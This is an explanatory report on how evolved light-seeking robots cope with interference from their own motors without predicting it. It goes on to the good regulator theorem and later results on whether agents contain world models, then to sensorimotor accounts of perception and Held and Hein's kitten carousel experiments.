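The interference is below 0.01 at a motor activity of 0.4, 0.5 at 0.5, and above 0.99 at 0.6, whether the motor runs forwards or backwards. A robot that never exceeds about 0.4 on either motor has almost no interference in its sensors, but it moves slowly.

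Garner and Egbert evolved five populations with this interference and analysed the fittest robot overall. Its ancestor's left motor had ranged from −0.96 to 0.10, with a median of −0.82, which would have overwhelmed the left sensor with interference most of the time. The new robot's left motor stayed between −0.42 and −0.32, with a median of −0.38, and never interfered with its sensor. The right motor was usually either just below the threshold of 0.5 or close to its maximum of 0.84, because the robot had two ways of staying near the lamp.

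For seven of the twelve lamp positions, the robot used a slow version of its ancestor's orbit, reversing past the lamp and then driving forwards again. Its left motor always runs backwards at about 0.38, so it can only move forwards if its right motor runs forwards faster than that. With the right motor at 0.44, for instance, it would move forwards at 0.06 with an interference of only about 0.05. By driving slowly, the robot avoids nearly all of the interference.

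For the other five positions, the robot circled the lamp anticlockwise and never reversed. Its right motor ran fast and constantly filled the right sensor with interference, but that sensor faced away from the lamp, so the interference did no harm. The left sensor faced the lamp and stayed free of interference because the left motor was slow. Garner and Egbert call this keeping "one eye on the prize".

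The loose circle follows from the published motor values. With the left motor at −0.38 and the right at 0.84, the robot moves forwards at 0.46 and turns left by about 17 degrees per unit of time. It traces a circle with a radius of about 1.5 units and takes about 21 units of time to complete a lap. The trials in which this robot evolved lasted only 10 units, so the algorithm never scored a complete lap. It selected for getting near the lamp despite the interference, and the stable circling was a by-product.

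This orbit works only because each motor disturbs a single sensor. If the right motor also disturbed the left sensor, the robot would have to slow both motors to avoid the disturbance, which would work only for tasks it can do slowly. Garner and Egbert say it isn't clear whether avoidance would still work in a body with many more sensors and motors, although prediction would also become harder.

### Making noise at the right moment

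Many self-caused signals have no threshold speed below which they disappear. In the second kind of interference, $\psi(m) = m^2$, every movement causes some interference, and faster movement causes more. Garner and Egbert gave the robots 20 units of time per trial in case they needed to move more slowly.

The fittest robot again kept its left motor within a narrower range than its ancestor had, which greatly reduced the interference on that side. Its right motor still varied widely and made a lot of noise, but most of that noise came while the right sensor was detecting the lamp.

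The robot reverses towards the lamp with its right motor turning slowly, say at −0.3, which adds only 0.045 to what the controller receives from the right sensor. Then the lamp comes out of the blind wedge at close range. If the light reading jumps to 3, the light adds 1.5. The controller responds by driving the right motor forward in a burst, say to 0.8, which adds another 0.32. The controller now receives 1.82 instead of the 1.5 it would have received from the light alone.

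The noise does no harm because it comes after the robot has detected the lamp. It only makes the light seem stronger than it is, and the robot can drive away without knowing exactly how bright the light is. The rest of the time the motor runs slowly, so its noise is low and easy to distinguish from the sudden appearance of the lamp. In people, self-produced touches feel weaker than external ones, whereas this robot's own activity strengthens the signal it responds to.

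This arrangement could have run out of control, because light on the right sensor drives the right motor, which in turn stimulates the right sensor. Two things prevent this. The burst of motor activity moves the robot forwards, which takes the lamp out of view. The network's response also fades by itself, as Garner and Egbert showed by giving the right sensor an artificial light that came on and stayed on. The motor activity peaked and then quickly fell, even though the light was still strong enough to keep the input neuron at its maximum output.

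In the same test without interference from the left motor, the robot's response to the light was weaker and shorter. Normally, when the right sensor detects the lamp, the left motor runs harder in reverse. This raises the left sensor's reading even though no light is falling on it, and the extra input strengthens and prolongs the robot's response. The left sensor, which often receives no light, therefore gives the controller a signal about the left motor.

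When the lamp is close by on its left, this robot also circles the lamp, and the interference helps sustain the circling. Light on the left sensor increases the activity of both motors. The robot turns towards the lamp, which keeps the light on the left sensor, and the interference from the motors affects the controller in the same direction as the light.

The robot depended heavily on the interference from its own motors. With the interference removed, it reached the lamp from only 2 of the 12 starting positions, both times because its path happened to pass close by, and it stayed in orbit in only one of those cases. In the main text, Garner and Egbert attribute the failures to removing the interference from the left sensor alone, but in the caption under the robot's paths they state that they removed all of it.

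The result shows that the controller had come to rely on its interference, not that it benefited from it. Its ancestor did the task well without any interference. A controller that evolves with a constant background signal will adjust to it, much as a person used to a heavy door will pull too hard on a light one. Garner and Egbert don't report fitness scores for the different robots, so it's unclear whether this one ever outperformed a robot with clean sensors.

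### Telling slow signals from fast ones

With either of these kinds of interference, a robot can make the noise constant by running its motors at a constant speed. The third kind rules this out. The interference is a wave,

$$\psi = \frac{1 + \sin c}{2},$$

and motor activity controls how fast its phase $c$ advances. The wave always runs from 0 to 1 and back. With the motor off it moves very slowly, and the faster the motor runs, the faster it goes.

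The motor's current activity isn't enough to predict this interference, because the phase depends on everything the motor has done since the start of the run. To subtract the wave, a controller would have to keep a running total of the motor's activity. If its estimate of the wave's speed were 1% too low and it had no way to correct itself, then after 50 waves it would be half a wave behind. It would predict a peak during a trough, and subtracting that prediction would make the reading worse.

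The robot instead relied on the wave being much faster than changes in the light. For example, an input neuron might give its full output whenever its input is above 2, where the input is 2.5 times the sum of the wave and the light reading. In the dark, the input swings between 0 and 2.5, so the neuron reaches full output only near the top of each wave, and its output drops in between. If the light reading rises to 1, the input swings between 2.5 and 5, and the neuron gives its full output all the time. The rest of the network can therefore detect the light from the absence of these drops in output. This takes about one wave, so faster waves allow quicker detection.

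The evolved network's input neurons worked in roughly this way. Their biases, which determine how easily a neuron reaches full output, had risen from −0.75 and 0.99 in the ancestor to 4.67 and 3.73. Evolution fixed these values, so the robot doesn't have to predict anything about its interference while it drives.

A flash of light barely registers if it falls within the peak of a wave of motor interference, which was a problem for a robot whose ancestor relied on short, sharp flashes. The new robot's behaviour changed in two ways that made the light easier to detect. Its motors typically ran faster than its ancestor's, which sped up the waves, and its back-and-forth orbit was much slower, which kept the lamp in view for longer each time. The waves could then be ten times as fast as the changes in the light.

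The second change depends on the lamp never moving or flickering, which means the light readings change only because the robot moves. The robot therefore controls the timing of the light signal and the noise, and it could adjust both.

This robot also came to depend on its interference. Normally, light on the left sensor makes both motors more active and switches the robot from reversing to driving forwards. When Garner and Egbert removed the interference from the left sensor, the same light made both motors less active. The waves cause constant small swings in the motors, so the robot circles the lamp in an ellipse. After each flash of light, the motors take a long time to settle, so the speed of the waves keeps changing as the robot approaches the lamp.

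The dropouts in the real network must be very shallow. The published equations and biases give the left input neuron an output in the dark of 0.991 at the bottom of a wave and 0.999 at the top, and the right neuron 0.977 and 0.998. The rest of the network therefore detects changes of about 1% or 2% of a neuron's range, which is possible in a simulation with no noise inside the neurons. In a physical circuit or a brain, random variation of a few per cent could hide the dropouts, so the robot would probably need a different setting or have to average over many waves.

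### Why the algorithm may have missed subtraction

These robots show that a controller can cope with its own interference by changing its behaviour. Garner and Egbert conclude that an agent with a body doesn't need an internal predictive model for this, though whether that's right depends partly on what counts as a model. It's much less clear how often evolution would produce such strategies, or whether it would ever favour subtracting the interference instead.

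The article analyses only the fittest robot for each kind of interference. Other runs of the algorithm might have led to other strategies, including subtraction, and the article doesn't describe enough runs to estimate how likely that is.

The starting point also matters, because every population that faced interference descended from robots that could already reach the lamp well. Slowing one motor changes such a robot much less than building a predictor would. Garner and Egbert accept this, and suggest that the strategies they found are much closer to the ancestor than subtraction is. They add that this may be relevant to animals, whose nervous systems also had to adapt to new kinds of interference by modifying what was already there. Populations that didn't descend from the ancestor also evolved the basic strategy of driving forwards when there is light and reversing when there is none,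 so it isn't an accident of one run. Starting the interference experiments from random controllers would show whether the coping strategies also evolve without that ancestor.

The size of the algorithm's random changes may also have worked against subtraction. According to Garner and Egbert, each new copy of a controller has every parameter changed at random, with a standard deviation of a fifth of the parameter's full range, or 2 for a connection strength between −5 and 5. Subtraction needs a prediction that closely matches the interference, which would be hard to refine with changes this large. A strategy like "keep the left motor slow" still works when many of the parameters are a little off.

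If the interference is constant, a network can cancel it without prediction by using a suitable bias in its input neurons. Garner and Egbert write that the algorithm couldn't fully do this because it limited biases to between −5 and 5, but this seems possible with the numbers they publish. Interference at full strength adds 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 to a neuron's input, so lowering the bias by 2.5 would cancel it. The ancestor's biases are −0.75 and 0.99, and both could be lowered that much without going below −5.

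The same goes for a solution to the wave interference that they consider out of reach, an input neuron that stays quiet unless the light is strong. They estimate that it needs a bias of around 12. By the published equations, a bias of −5 would hold the neuron's output below 8% in the dark, whatever the wave was doing, and a lamp 1 unit away and straight in front of the sensor would raise the output to at least 78%. If this is right, the algorithm missed a simple solution that was available to it, so its failure to find subtraction is weak evidence that subtraction is a poor or even a difficult solution.

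Garner and Egbert did not compare the evolved robots with one that subtracts self-caused input, so nobody knows how much worse the evolved strategies perform. They could have built a controller that subtracts by hand, or evolved a larger network whose input neurons also receive the motor signals, and compared the scores.

### How much depends on the task

Driving to a lamp suits these strategies unusually well, because the robot only needs to know roughly where the lamp is and can choose how fast to move and when. Suppose instead that it had to keep both motors at full speed and report a faint, brief flash from a lamp it couldn't approach. It couldn't time its noise to match the flash, because it wouldn't know when the flash was coming, and it couldn't make the flash last longer. Predicting the noise and subtracting it might then be the only good option.

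The electric fish is closer to this situation, because it needs its own pulses and cannot control its prey's faint signal. This may be partly why its brain learned to cancel the pulse, but the fish and the robot differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Timing the noise to coincide with the signal may also be hard to transfer to other sensors. A light sensor with a single reading doesn't show where extra stimulation came from, so noise that arrives with the light makes the light seem brighter. But if a robot's arm swings in front of its camera just as an object appears, the arm hides part of the object. Garner and Egbert acknowledge that their robot's trick may not work with more complex sensors, but think richer bodies might offer other tricks.

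They also question how much laboratory experiments reveal about everyday life. In the force-matching task, a participant can only press on a finger or move a lever. People outside the laboratory can move more slowly, wait, look from another angle or hold still to listen. An experiment that removes these options tends to make prediction look more important than it is. This is a reasonable point about where the evidence comes from, but the tickling experiments still suggest that people predict their own touch. Whether they would do it less with more freedom is a question for experiments on people.

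### Work since 2022

No one seems to have replicated or extended the model as of late 2026. Garner and Egbert presented part of it in a short abstract at an artificial life conference in 2022, the year the full article came out. Egbert's publication list on dblp, last updated in May 2025, shows Garner only on the article and its preprint. A similar list on csauthors.net, which runs to 2025, includes no later paper on the model. Egbert's newer papers are on other subjects, such as cognitive control in virtual reality and a continuous-time version of a Turing machine. The journal's page for the article showed one citation in early 2026.

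The model would be fairly easy to extend, since it has one lamp, ten neurons and a few published equations. The most informative change would probably be to let the lamp flicker or move by itself, so that the robot no longer controls the timing of the light. Adding noise to the neurons would test whether the robot that relies on 1% dropouts could still work outside a perfect simulation.

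## Does coping without prediction mean having no internal model?

Coping without prediction doesn't necessarily mean having no internal model, because the term can mean two things. One is a forward model inside the agent. The robots that Garner and Egbert evolved seem to cope without one, although the published tests don't quite rule one out. The other is an outside observer's description of the agent, in which the agent's internal states count as beliefs about its surroundings. A 2025 theorem shows that an observer can give such a description of any agent that keeps succeeding at its task, even one that predicts nothing.

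### Why identical inputs seem to call for a model

A fairly bright light can give the robot's controller the same reading as the robot's own motor does in complete darkness. To respond to the light and ignore its own interference, the robot has to treat identical readings differently. It therefore seems to need extra knowledge, and a prediction of its own interference is the obvious candidate.

In *Doing without representing*, Clark and Toribio (1994) called problems that seem to require internal representations *representation-hungry*. In Garner and Egbert's summary, a problem qualifies if the agent has to reason about things that are absent, don't exist or could have happened but didn't, as when someone plans a route around a road that will close tomorrow. It also qualifies if what matters to the agent shows up in its senses in a "complex and unruly" way, so that it must respond differently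 to similar inputs or similarly to different ones. A burglar alarm with a motion sensor has this second kind of problem, because the owner and a burglar can produce the same signal as they cross the hall, while two burglars can produce very different ones.

Prediction meets the condition about absent things because it concerns something that hasn't happened yet. But Garner and Egbert point out that prediction is supposed to solve the problem of separating self-caused from external input, and that problem meets only the condition about unruly inputs. An agent that can separate the two kinds of input in some other way doesn't need to predict.

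### Making the inputs stop being identical

Garner and Egbert accept that telling truly identical inputs apart may well require a representation. But they argue that an agent with a body rarely has to do this, because its own activity shapes both the interference and the signal from the environment, so it can act in ways that make the two look different.

In their published equations, light and interference have equal weight in the reading and the interference never exceeds 1, so the motor can add at most 0.5. A lamp 3 units away, straight in front of the sensor, adds 0.25. With squared interference, the motor would add the same amount in the dark at a speed of about 0.71, so the reading is ambiguous. The lamp adds 0.5 at 2 units, equal to the motor's maximum, and 2 at half a unit. Any reading above 0.5 must therefore include some light. A robot that first sees the lamp at close range, as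 the evolved robots often did by reversing towards it, can detect it with a fixed threshold and no information about its motors.

A critic could object that the task was too easy, since the robot never had to separate identical inputs to find a lamp. Garner and Egbert agree that the task isn't representation-hungry and regard this as a main contribution of their work. The task seemed to need prediction, because subtracting the predicted self-caused input would have given the robot clean light readings to help it find the lamp, but the robot could find it without predicting anything.

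This is good evidence against the view that coping with self-caused input always takes a predictor. It is weaker support for the paper's further conclusion that fewer human abilities need representations than people assume. That depends on how often people can reshape their input, which a two-wheeled robot can't show. The freedom to reshape input matters in other simulations too. A robot that Beer and Williams studied used its relationship with its surroundings to remember a cue, and its network held the information only when the robot couldn't move while the cue was present.

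### The good regulator theorem

A well-known theorem seems to rule out controllers without models. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) defines a regulator as anything that acts to keep an outcome steady against disturbances, such as a heating system or a brain that controls body temperature. A regulator succeeds when it makes the outcome's Shannon entropy, a measure of how much the outcome varies, as low as possible.

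Suppose the weather is cold, mild or hot and the regulator controls the temperature of a room. If it sometimes heats the room to 20 degrees on cold days and sometimes to 22, it can lower the entropy by always choosing whichever temperature is more common overall. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy must therefore always produce the same outcome in the same weather. It might have two ways of producing that outcome, such as a gas heater and an electric one that both give 20 degrees, but it can drop either without doing any worse. It then has a rule that assigns one action to each kind of weather. Conant and Ashby count a regulator with such a rule as a model of the system, and they concluded that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment.

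The proof doesn't support so broad a conclusion. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the gas and electric heaters is just as successful, but it has no such rule. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that regulators like this exist and called them unnecessarily complex, so their theorem covers only the simplest of the best regulators.

The good regulator theorem also uses a very weak definition of a model. Wentworth (2021) notes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that merely copies the system's state to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator has exact access to the system's state, whereas the light-sensing robot gets only a mixed reading. The only criterion for a good regulator is low entropy, so a thermostat that reliably keeps a room far too hot counts as good, as Harwood (2024) points out in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good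 Regulator Theorem*. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) describes the theorem's premises as highly unlikely to hold in the real world.

Wentworth extended the result to regulators with incomplete information. The simplest of the best ones act as if they first worked out the probability of each possible state and then chose an action from those probabilities. They need not actually do so. For a regulator that must really store such a model, he gives four conditions:

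- It has to make the best possible decisions.
- Some of its information arrives early, and it has to keep that information until it decides.
- Storing information is costly, so it keeps as little as possible.
- Later information can give it any of many different tasks, enough that every difference in the probabilities matters for at least one of them.

The last condition explains why a model is useful. An agent that doesn't know what it will have to do must remember everything that might matter, while an agent with one task can discard whatever that task doesn't need. The evolved robot had only one task, and its score didn't penalise storing information.

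In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues also found that the range of tasks matters. They proved that anyone can recover a model of the environment from the choices of an agent that is good at a wide range of goals with many steps. For example, such an agent might choose between two goals involving a door that doesn't always open. It can press a left button and then aim for the door to open at most 60 times in 100 tries, or press a right button and aim for more than 60. If the door opens 70% of the time, the agent should press the right button. If the threshold is raised from 60 to past about 70, the agent should switch to the left button, and the switching point reveals the probability. Their formula puts the estimate within about 0.065 of the true 0.7 if the agent is perfect at goals of up to 101 steps.

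Richens and colleagues also proved that no useful model can be recovered this way from agents that are good only at immediate goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended their main result to agents that act partly at random and to environments that agents can't fully observe. Neither the main result nor its extension applies to a robot that only ever drives to a lamp, because nobody can give it other goals and see what it chooses.

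### Beliefs that an observer attributes

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that does cover such a robot. Their theorem doesn't assume that the controller can observe everything about the system it controls, which a related result by Baltieri and others in the same group, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), does assume.

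In the new theorem, the agent has internal states $x$ and the environment has states $y$. The agent's current state determines its action, and its next state depends on its current state and the sensor reading. The environment's current state and the agent's action together determine the environment's next state and the sensor reading. An observer chooses which combinations of $x$ and $y$ count as success, for example all those in which a room is between 19 and 25 degrees, or in which an animal's body temperature is within safe limits.

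The agent is a good regulator if there is a set $R$ of successful combinations that the agent and environment never leave once they are in it. $R$ must contain at least one combination. The observer can then define the agent's beliefs in state $x$ as

$$B(x) = \{\,y : (x,y) \in R\,\},$$

which is the set of environment states that occur together with $x$ in $R$.

Virgo and colleagues proved that these beliefs change as a reasonable person's would. Suppose someone starts with the beliefs $B(x)$ and uses the agent's action and what it sensed to work out which environment states are still possible. The agent's new beliefs will include all of those states, and may include others because the theorem allows the agent to forget. In every state that the agent can reach from $R$, its beliefs also imply that it is succeeding. Conversely, if an observer can give an agent beliefs that meet these requirements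 in that environment, the agent is a good regulator there.

A very simple robot can meet these requirements. Suppose a robot with no sensors has to stay within one step of a lamp on a straight track. It has two internal states, "forward" and "back". In "forward" it steps forward and switches to "back", and in "back" it steps back and switches to "forward". If it starts at the lamp in "forward", it will move back and forth between the lamp and the next position forever. An observer can say that it believes it is at the lamp whenever it is in "forward", and one step past the lamp whenever it is in "back".

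The robot would also succeed if it started one step before the lamp in "forward". An observer who includes this case in $R$ would say that a robot in "forward" believes it is either at the lamp or one step before it. The robot works the same way under both descriptions, so its beliefs depend partly on the observer's choice of $R$. Virgo and colleagues say that the beliefs belong to the observer as much as to the agent, although the patterns in the agent's behaviour that make the description possible are real.

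The theorem also covers motor-driven interference, because it allows the sensor reading to depend on the agent's action. Garner and Egbert's simulation has no randomness and advances in small steps, as the theorem requires, and their robots settle into stable orbits around the lamp. An observer can therefore interpret each robot as having a model of its world that includes how its motors disturb its sensors. This would be true whether the robot subtracts the interference or keeps its motors too slow to cause any.

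So the theorem can't show which mechanism a robot uses. It doesn't show that the robot calculates its beliefs, stores them in a particular part of its network or predicts a sensor reading. It also doesn't show that the observer's model is the only one that fits, and Virgo and colleagues write that a simpler model may sometimes make more sense.

Virgo and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a doorstop and a detective. A doorstop does its job by staying where it is, and since it has only one internal state, the beliefs attributed to it never change. They call this interpretation trivial and see no particular reason to take it seriously. A detective, however, needs to update their beliefs with each clue to solve the case. Most agents of interest fall between the two, so Virgo and colleagues don't share Conant and Ashby's view that designers should always start by building a model.

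### How to look for a hidden predictor

Only tests on the robot itself can show whether it predicts its interference. Removing the interference may seem the obvious test, and the robot that evolved with squared interference then reached the lamp from only 2 of 12 starting positions. But a robot that subtracts would fail too, because it would go on subtracting interference that was no longer there. With $\lambda = 0.5$, its estimate of the light would become

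$$\hat s = s - m^2.$$

With the motor at 0.8, a light of 0.5 would give an estimate of −0.14, so the robot would miss a lamp in plain view. The 2-of-12 result therefore shows that the robot relies on its interference, but not how it uses it.

The same problem affects Garner and Egbert's finding that this robot responds more weakly to a light on its right when the interference on its left is removed. The most natural reading is that the interference helps to drive the response. But a robot that subtracts predicted interference could also respond more weakly, because without the interference its estimate on the left would be falsely below zero.

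A better test, possible in a simulation, would send the network the interference without the motor signal, and then the motor signal without the interference. If the network uses the motor signal to subtract the interference, the two should have opposite effects on the neurons that respond to light and cancel when combined. At a motor speed of 0.8, the interference alone adds 0.32 to the reading, so the motor signal alone should act like a reading of −0.32.

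This opposite *after-effect* corresponds to the negative image in electric fish. The fish's negative image fades as its brain adjusts, but the robot's connections don't change during a run, so its after-effect would last. The after-effect should also depend on speed, falling to 0.02 when the motor runs at 0.2. If it were the same at every speed, it would show only a constant bias in the network. The motor neurons also send signals to the rest of the network for other reasons, so the experimenter should run the same test on the ancestor, which never faced interference.

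An experimenter could also train a simple readout to estimate the predicted interference from the activity of the six interneurons, the neurons between input and output. Success alone would be weak evidence of prediction, because the interneurons drive the motors and, with squared interference, motor activity determines the interference exactly. The readout might therefore work even on the ancestor. If it did much better on the evolved robot, that would be more interesting, but the experimenter would then need to alter the decoded signal and check that the robot's response to light changed by the matching amount.

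The wave interference allows a cleaner decoding test because the wave's position can't be read from the motors' current activity. The experimenter could disconnect the sensors, let the motors run at varying speeds, and test whether the position the wave would have reached can still be decoded from the interneurons. If it could be after several waves, the network would have to be keeping track of its own motor activity, which is most of what it would need to predict the interference.

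The simplest check is whether the robot moves differently from its ancestor. A controller that subtracted the interference perfectly could keep its ancestor's movements, so a large change suggests another strategy, provided that the control robot, which evolved without interference, changed less.

This evidence is strongest for the robot with threshold interference. Its left motor ran too slowly to cause noticeable interference, so a predictor on that side would have almost nothing to remove. In general, though, a robot could slow down and also subtract predicted interference, since slowing down reduces its prediction errors. If a robot's movement didn't change, that wouldn't prove it was subtracting either, because the interference might not matter for the task.

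For the wave interference, Garner and Egbert found a mechanism that can work without prediction, in which the input neurons have biases that suit the size of the waves. The robot with squared interference is the least certain case, because its right motor was noisy and varied more widely than the ancestor's or the control's. The after-effect test would be most useful on that robot's right side, where Garner and Egbert's account implies that the motor noise adds to the response to the lamp. In a subtracting network, the noise would have no net effect.

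## Why do sensorimotor accounts hold that perception depends on self-caused change?

Sensorimotor accounts hold that people perceive by knowing how their own movements change what they sense. When a person turns their head, the scene sweeps across their eyes. On this view, that sweep is part of how they see the room, so the brain doesn't need to remove it. There is fairly good but disputed evidence that self-caused change helps animals learn to see. It is harder to test whether perceiving consists in knowing about such changes, and defenders of these accounts have had to explain how people can see while keeping still.

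Sensorimotor accounts build on the work of the American psychologist James Gibson, who argued in the 1960s that the same stimulation can inform a person about both their own movements and the world. People usually assume instead that receptors in the muscles and joints register a person's movements, while the eyes and ears register the world.

A little geometry shows how. Suppose a person walks at speed $v$ towards a door of width $w$ at distance $Z$. The door takes up a visual angle of about $\theta = w/Z$, which grows at a rate of $\dot\theta = wv/Z^2$, so

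$$\frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{Z}{v}.$$

A door 1 metre wide and 5 metres away spans about 0.2 radians. As a person walks towards it at 1 metre per second, this angle grows by about 0.04 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 5 seconds, the time the person will take to reach the door. The expansion therefore depends on both the door's distance and the walker's speed. If the door's image expanded while the rest of the view stayed the same, the door would be moving towards the person.

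Gibson thought that the image has to change but that it doesn't matter who causes the change, so a passenger in a wheelchair could pick up the same information as a walker. Later sensorimotor accounts give the perceiver's own actions a larger role.

### Learning which lever does what

Nothing in a nerve signal marks it as coming from the eye or the ear. O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, therefore compare the brain to a team of engineers steering an underwater vessel by remote control after a sea monster has mixed up the cables. The engineers no longer know which screens show the camera images or which levers move the arms, but they can find out by pressing each lever and watching what changes.

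The rules that the engineers discover are sensorimotor contingencies. Some of these rules come from the sense organ. When a person blinks, the image on the retina goes blank, but sounds carry on. When they turn their head, the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other changes. According to O'Regan and Noë, such rules make seeing different from hearing.

Other rules come from the object. As a person walks around a cube, its outline changes in ways that a sphere's doesn't. O'Regan and Noë's clearest example is a long straight line. If the eye moves off the line, the line's image on the retina curves and the pattern of activity in the brain changes drastically, but if the eye moves along the line, the same receptors stay stimulated and the pattern stays the same. This would be true even if the optic nerve were scrambled, so the brain could recognise straightness by this rule without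 first producing a straight picture.

The account differs most clearly from von Holst and Mittelstaedt's in how the brain handles the effect of an eye movement. In their scheme, the brain uses a copy of the motor command to remove that effect. O'Regan and Noë think the brain can use the effect as it is, without a mechanism to correct the distorted image. But the brain still needs some information about the movement. A motionless eye looking at a motionless cat also gets an unchanging image, so an unchanging image indicates a straight line only if the eye has moved.

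O'Regan and Noë say that a perceiver has *mastery* of these rules, a practical skill like riding a bicycle. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist Donald MacKay. Someone who holds a bottle without moving their hand soon gets very little sensation from it, but still feels that they are holding a bottle. They are ready for what would happen if they moved. Sliding the hand up would bring the fingers closer together at the neck, and sliding it down would bring them to the rough paper label.

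### A book on the table and a book next door

A person can be aware of a book on the table in front of them and of another they remember leaving in the next room. O'Regan and Noë use two properties to explain why only the first awareness has a sensory quality. The first is *bodiliness*, which means that moving the body changes the input. If the person blinks or leans sideways, the input from the book on the table changes, but their awareness of the book next door stays the same. The second is *grabbiness*, which means that a sudden outside event can grab the person's attention. If a mouse nudges the book on the table, their eyes will flick towards it, but a mouse could move the book next door without their noticing.

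The marks apply to touch too. Someone closing their hand around a pebble feels its edges shift and notices at once if somebody tugs at it. Neither happens when they only remember a pebble.

In this report's terms, bodiliness depends on reafference and grabbiness depends on exafference that attracts attention, so the account needs both kinds of input. O'Regan later added a third mark, which Bishop and Martin describe in *Contemporary Sensorimotor Theory* as the world's "insubordinateness", meaning that the world can change without the perceiver's command.

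O'Regan and Noë also claim that these marks help explain why there is any experience at all. Clark and Toribio objected that a ping-pong robot could master its own sensorimotor contingencies and use them to win, yet it seems implausible that it has visual experiences. O'Regan and Noë agreed, because they considered that robot far too simple, but said that a robot that used its mastery thoughtfully and adaptably would have at least primitive visual experiences.

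According to Bishop and Martin, O'Regan and Noë have since come to disagree about what consciousness requires. Noë thinks consciousness needs life to begin. O'Regan thinks an agent needs a notion of itself and access to what it is doing to be conscious. By either standard, Garner and Egbert's light-seeking robots have no experiences, however well they handle their sensors.

### Four kinds of sensorimotor contingency

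"Mastery of sensorimotor contingencies" is hard to test without a clear definition of a contingency. *A Dynamical Systems Account of Sensorimotor Contingencies* (Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran, 2013) found that researchers had been using the term for several different things, and it defined four kinds of contingency. The table applies these definitions to a person holding a sponge between finger and thumb.

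| Structure | What it describes | With a sponge |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor environment | How the input would change with any movement, given only the body and the surroundings | Pressure rises as the fingers close and vanishes if they open wider than the sponge |
| Sensorimotor habitat | The paths the agent tends to take, given its internal workings as well | The person squeezes until the resistance reaches a certain level, lets go, and squeezes again |
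| Sensorimotor coordination | A reliable pattern in the habitat that helps with a task | The distance the fingers travel before turning back shows how soft the sponge is |
| Sensorimotor strategy | A way of organising such patterns that the agent prefers by some standard, such as speed | A worker with thousands of sponges to sort squeezes each one once, while a careful buyer squeezes several times |

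An experimenter finds the sensorimotor environment by setting the motor commands freely and recording what the sensors do, and finds the habitat by letting the agent choose its own commands. Two people with identical hands share a sensorimotor environment for the sponge but may have different habitats.

Buhrmann and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a simulated agent that moves along a circular track past bell-shaped objects. It has to approach the peak of a narrow object and move away from a wide one. A genetic algorithm set the parameters of its small neural network. The agent has a single sensor that measures how close the surface in front of it is, and the network receives only the rate at which this reading changes. If $f(x)$ is the sensor's reading at position $x$ and the agent moves at speed $v$, the network receives

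$$I = v\,f'(x).$$

The objects never move, so the agent causes all the changes in its input, and it receives no input when it stops. A single input can't identify an object. For example, a slope of 0.6 crossed at speed 0.25 gives the same input, 0.15, as a slope of 0.3 crossed at speed 0.5.

The equation describes the agent's sensorimotor environment. It has the same general form for both objects, with weaker inputs for the wide one, so it can't explain why the agent stays near one and leaves the other, which depends on the habitat. The evolved network always pushes the agent towards one of two speeds, about 0.6 in one direction or 0.2 in the other, and never towards a stop, so the agent can stay near a peak only by switching back and forth between the two speeds.

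Near a narrow object, the agent's movement changes its input enough to keep it switching between two tendencies, so it moves back and forth as it gradually approaches the peak. Near a wide object, it approaches in the same way at first, but then one tendency takes over and the agent moves away. Both patterns count as coordinations because they reliably help with the task. The task was too simple to illustrate strategies.

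Buhrmann and colleagues use this result to argue that Gibson's approach describes the sensorimotor environment well but leaves out what makes an agent move in one way rather than another. The agent's network and its surroundings together produce the regular swinging, so neither could explain it alone.

Pak (2023), in *Sensorimotor Contingencies*, reduces the scheme to two main ideas. A *sensorimotor constraint* is an immediate physical consequence of moving, and a *sensorimotor habit* is a pattern of action that unfolds over time. For example, a fielder who runs left sees the ball shift right, which is a constraint. To catch the ball, the fielder can run so that the ball's image rises at a constant speed and grows at a constant rate, which is a habit. A fielder who keeps this up will reach the landing point without having to work it out in advance.

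Pak also describes an experiment in which people wore a virtual reality headset that flashed whenever they looked at an invisible object. The flashes were identical, so a single flash revealed nothing about the object's shape, but people could work out its rough outline by moving their heads and noticing when the flashes came.

### The kittens in the carousel

The most famous evidence that self-caused change matters is an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They reared kittens in the dark and then put them in pairs in a lit carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its steps turned the carousel. The carousel carried the other kitten, so both received much the same visual stimulation. The passive kitten could move its legs, but this had no effect on where it went.

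Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a *visual cliff*, a surface with a shallow side and a side that looks like a steep drop. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so. Held and Hein concluded that animals need self-caused movement to develop visually guided behaviour.

The passive kittens might have been able to see the drop but been too inhibited to respond to it. In 1970, Hein and colleagues tested this by giving each kitten both kinds of experience, with one eye open while it walked and the other open while it was carried. The kittens succeeded on the cliff when they used the eye that had been open during walking and failed when they used the other. A general inhibition would have affected their performance with either eye.

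Visual skills also seem to develop in a particular order. Hein later reported that kittens can't learn to guide their paws by sight until they can guide their walking by sight. He suspected that all visually guided movement might depend on eye movements.

Held also tested adults who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around adjusted to the shift, but people whom an experimenter pushed in a wheelchair did not. In a follow-up experiment, people who steered their own wheelchairs also failed to adjust, so causing their own movement was not enough. Held concluded that people have to practise the particular behaviour that the prisms disturb.

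Other researchers had trouble repeating these results. Several found that people adapted equally well to distorting lenses whether they moved themselves or somebody else moved them, and a few found that people adapted without any movement. By the late 1970s, many researchers had concluded that self-caused movement helps people adapt but isn't essential.

Walk and colleagues challenged the kitten experiment in 1988 by letting passive kittens watch toy cars race around a track. These kittens learned to tell the two sides of the cliff apart, while kittens that got a similar amount of light but had nothing to hold their attention did not. Walk and colleagues concluded that passive kittens usually fail because they pay less attention.

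However, the kittens that watched the cars often moved their heads, so their own movements still changed what they saw. The experiment is good evidence that kittens don't need to walk to learn about depth, but it doesn't show that they could learn without any self-caused change. To test that, an experiment would also have to control their head and eye movements, which would be hard to do without affecting their attention.

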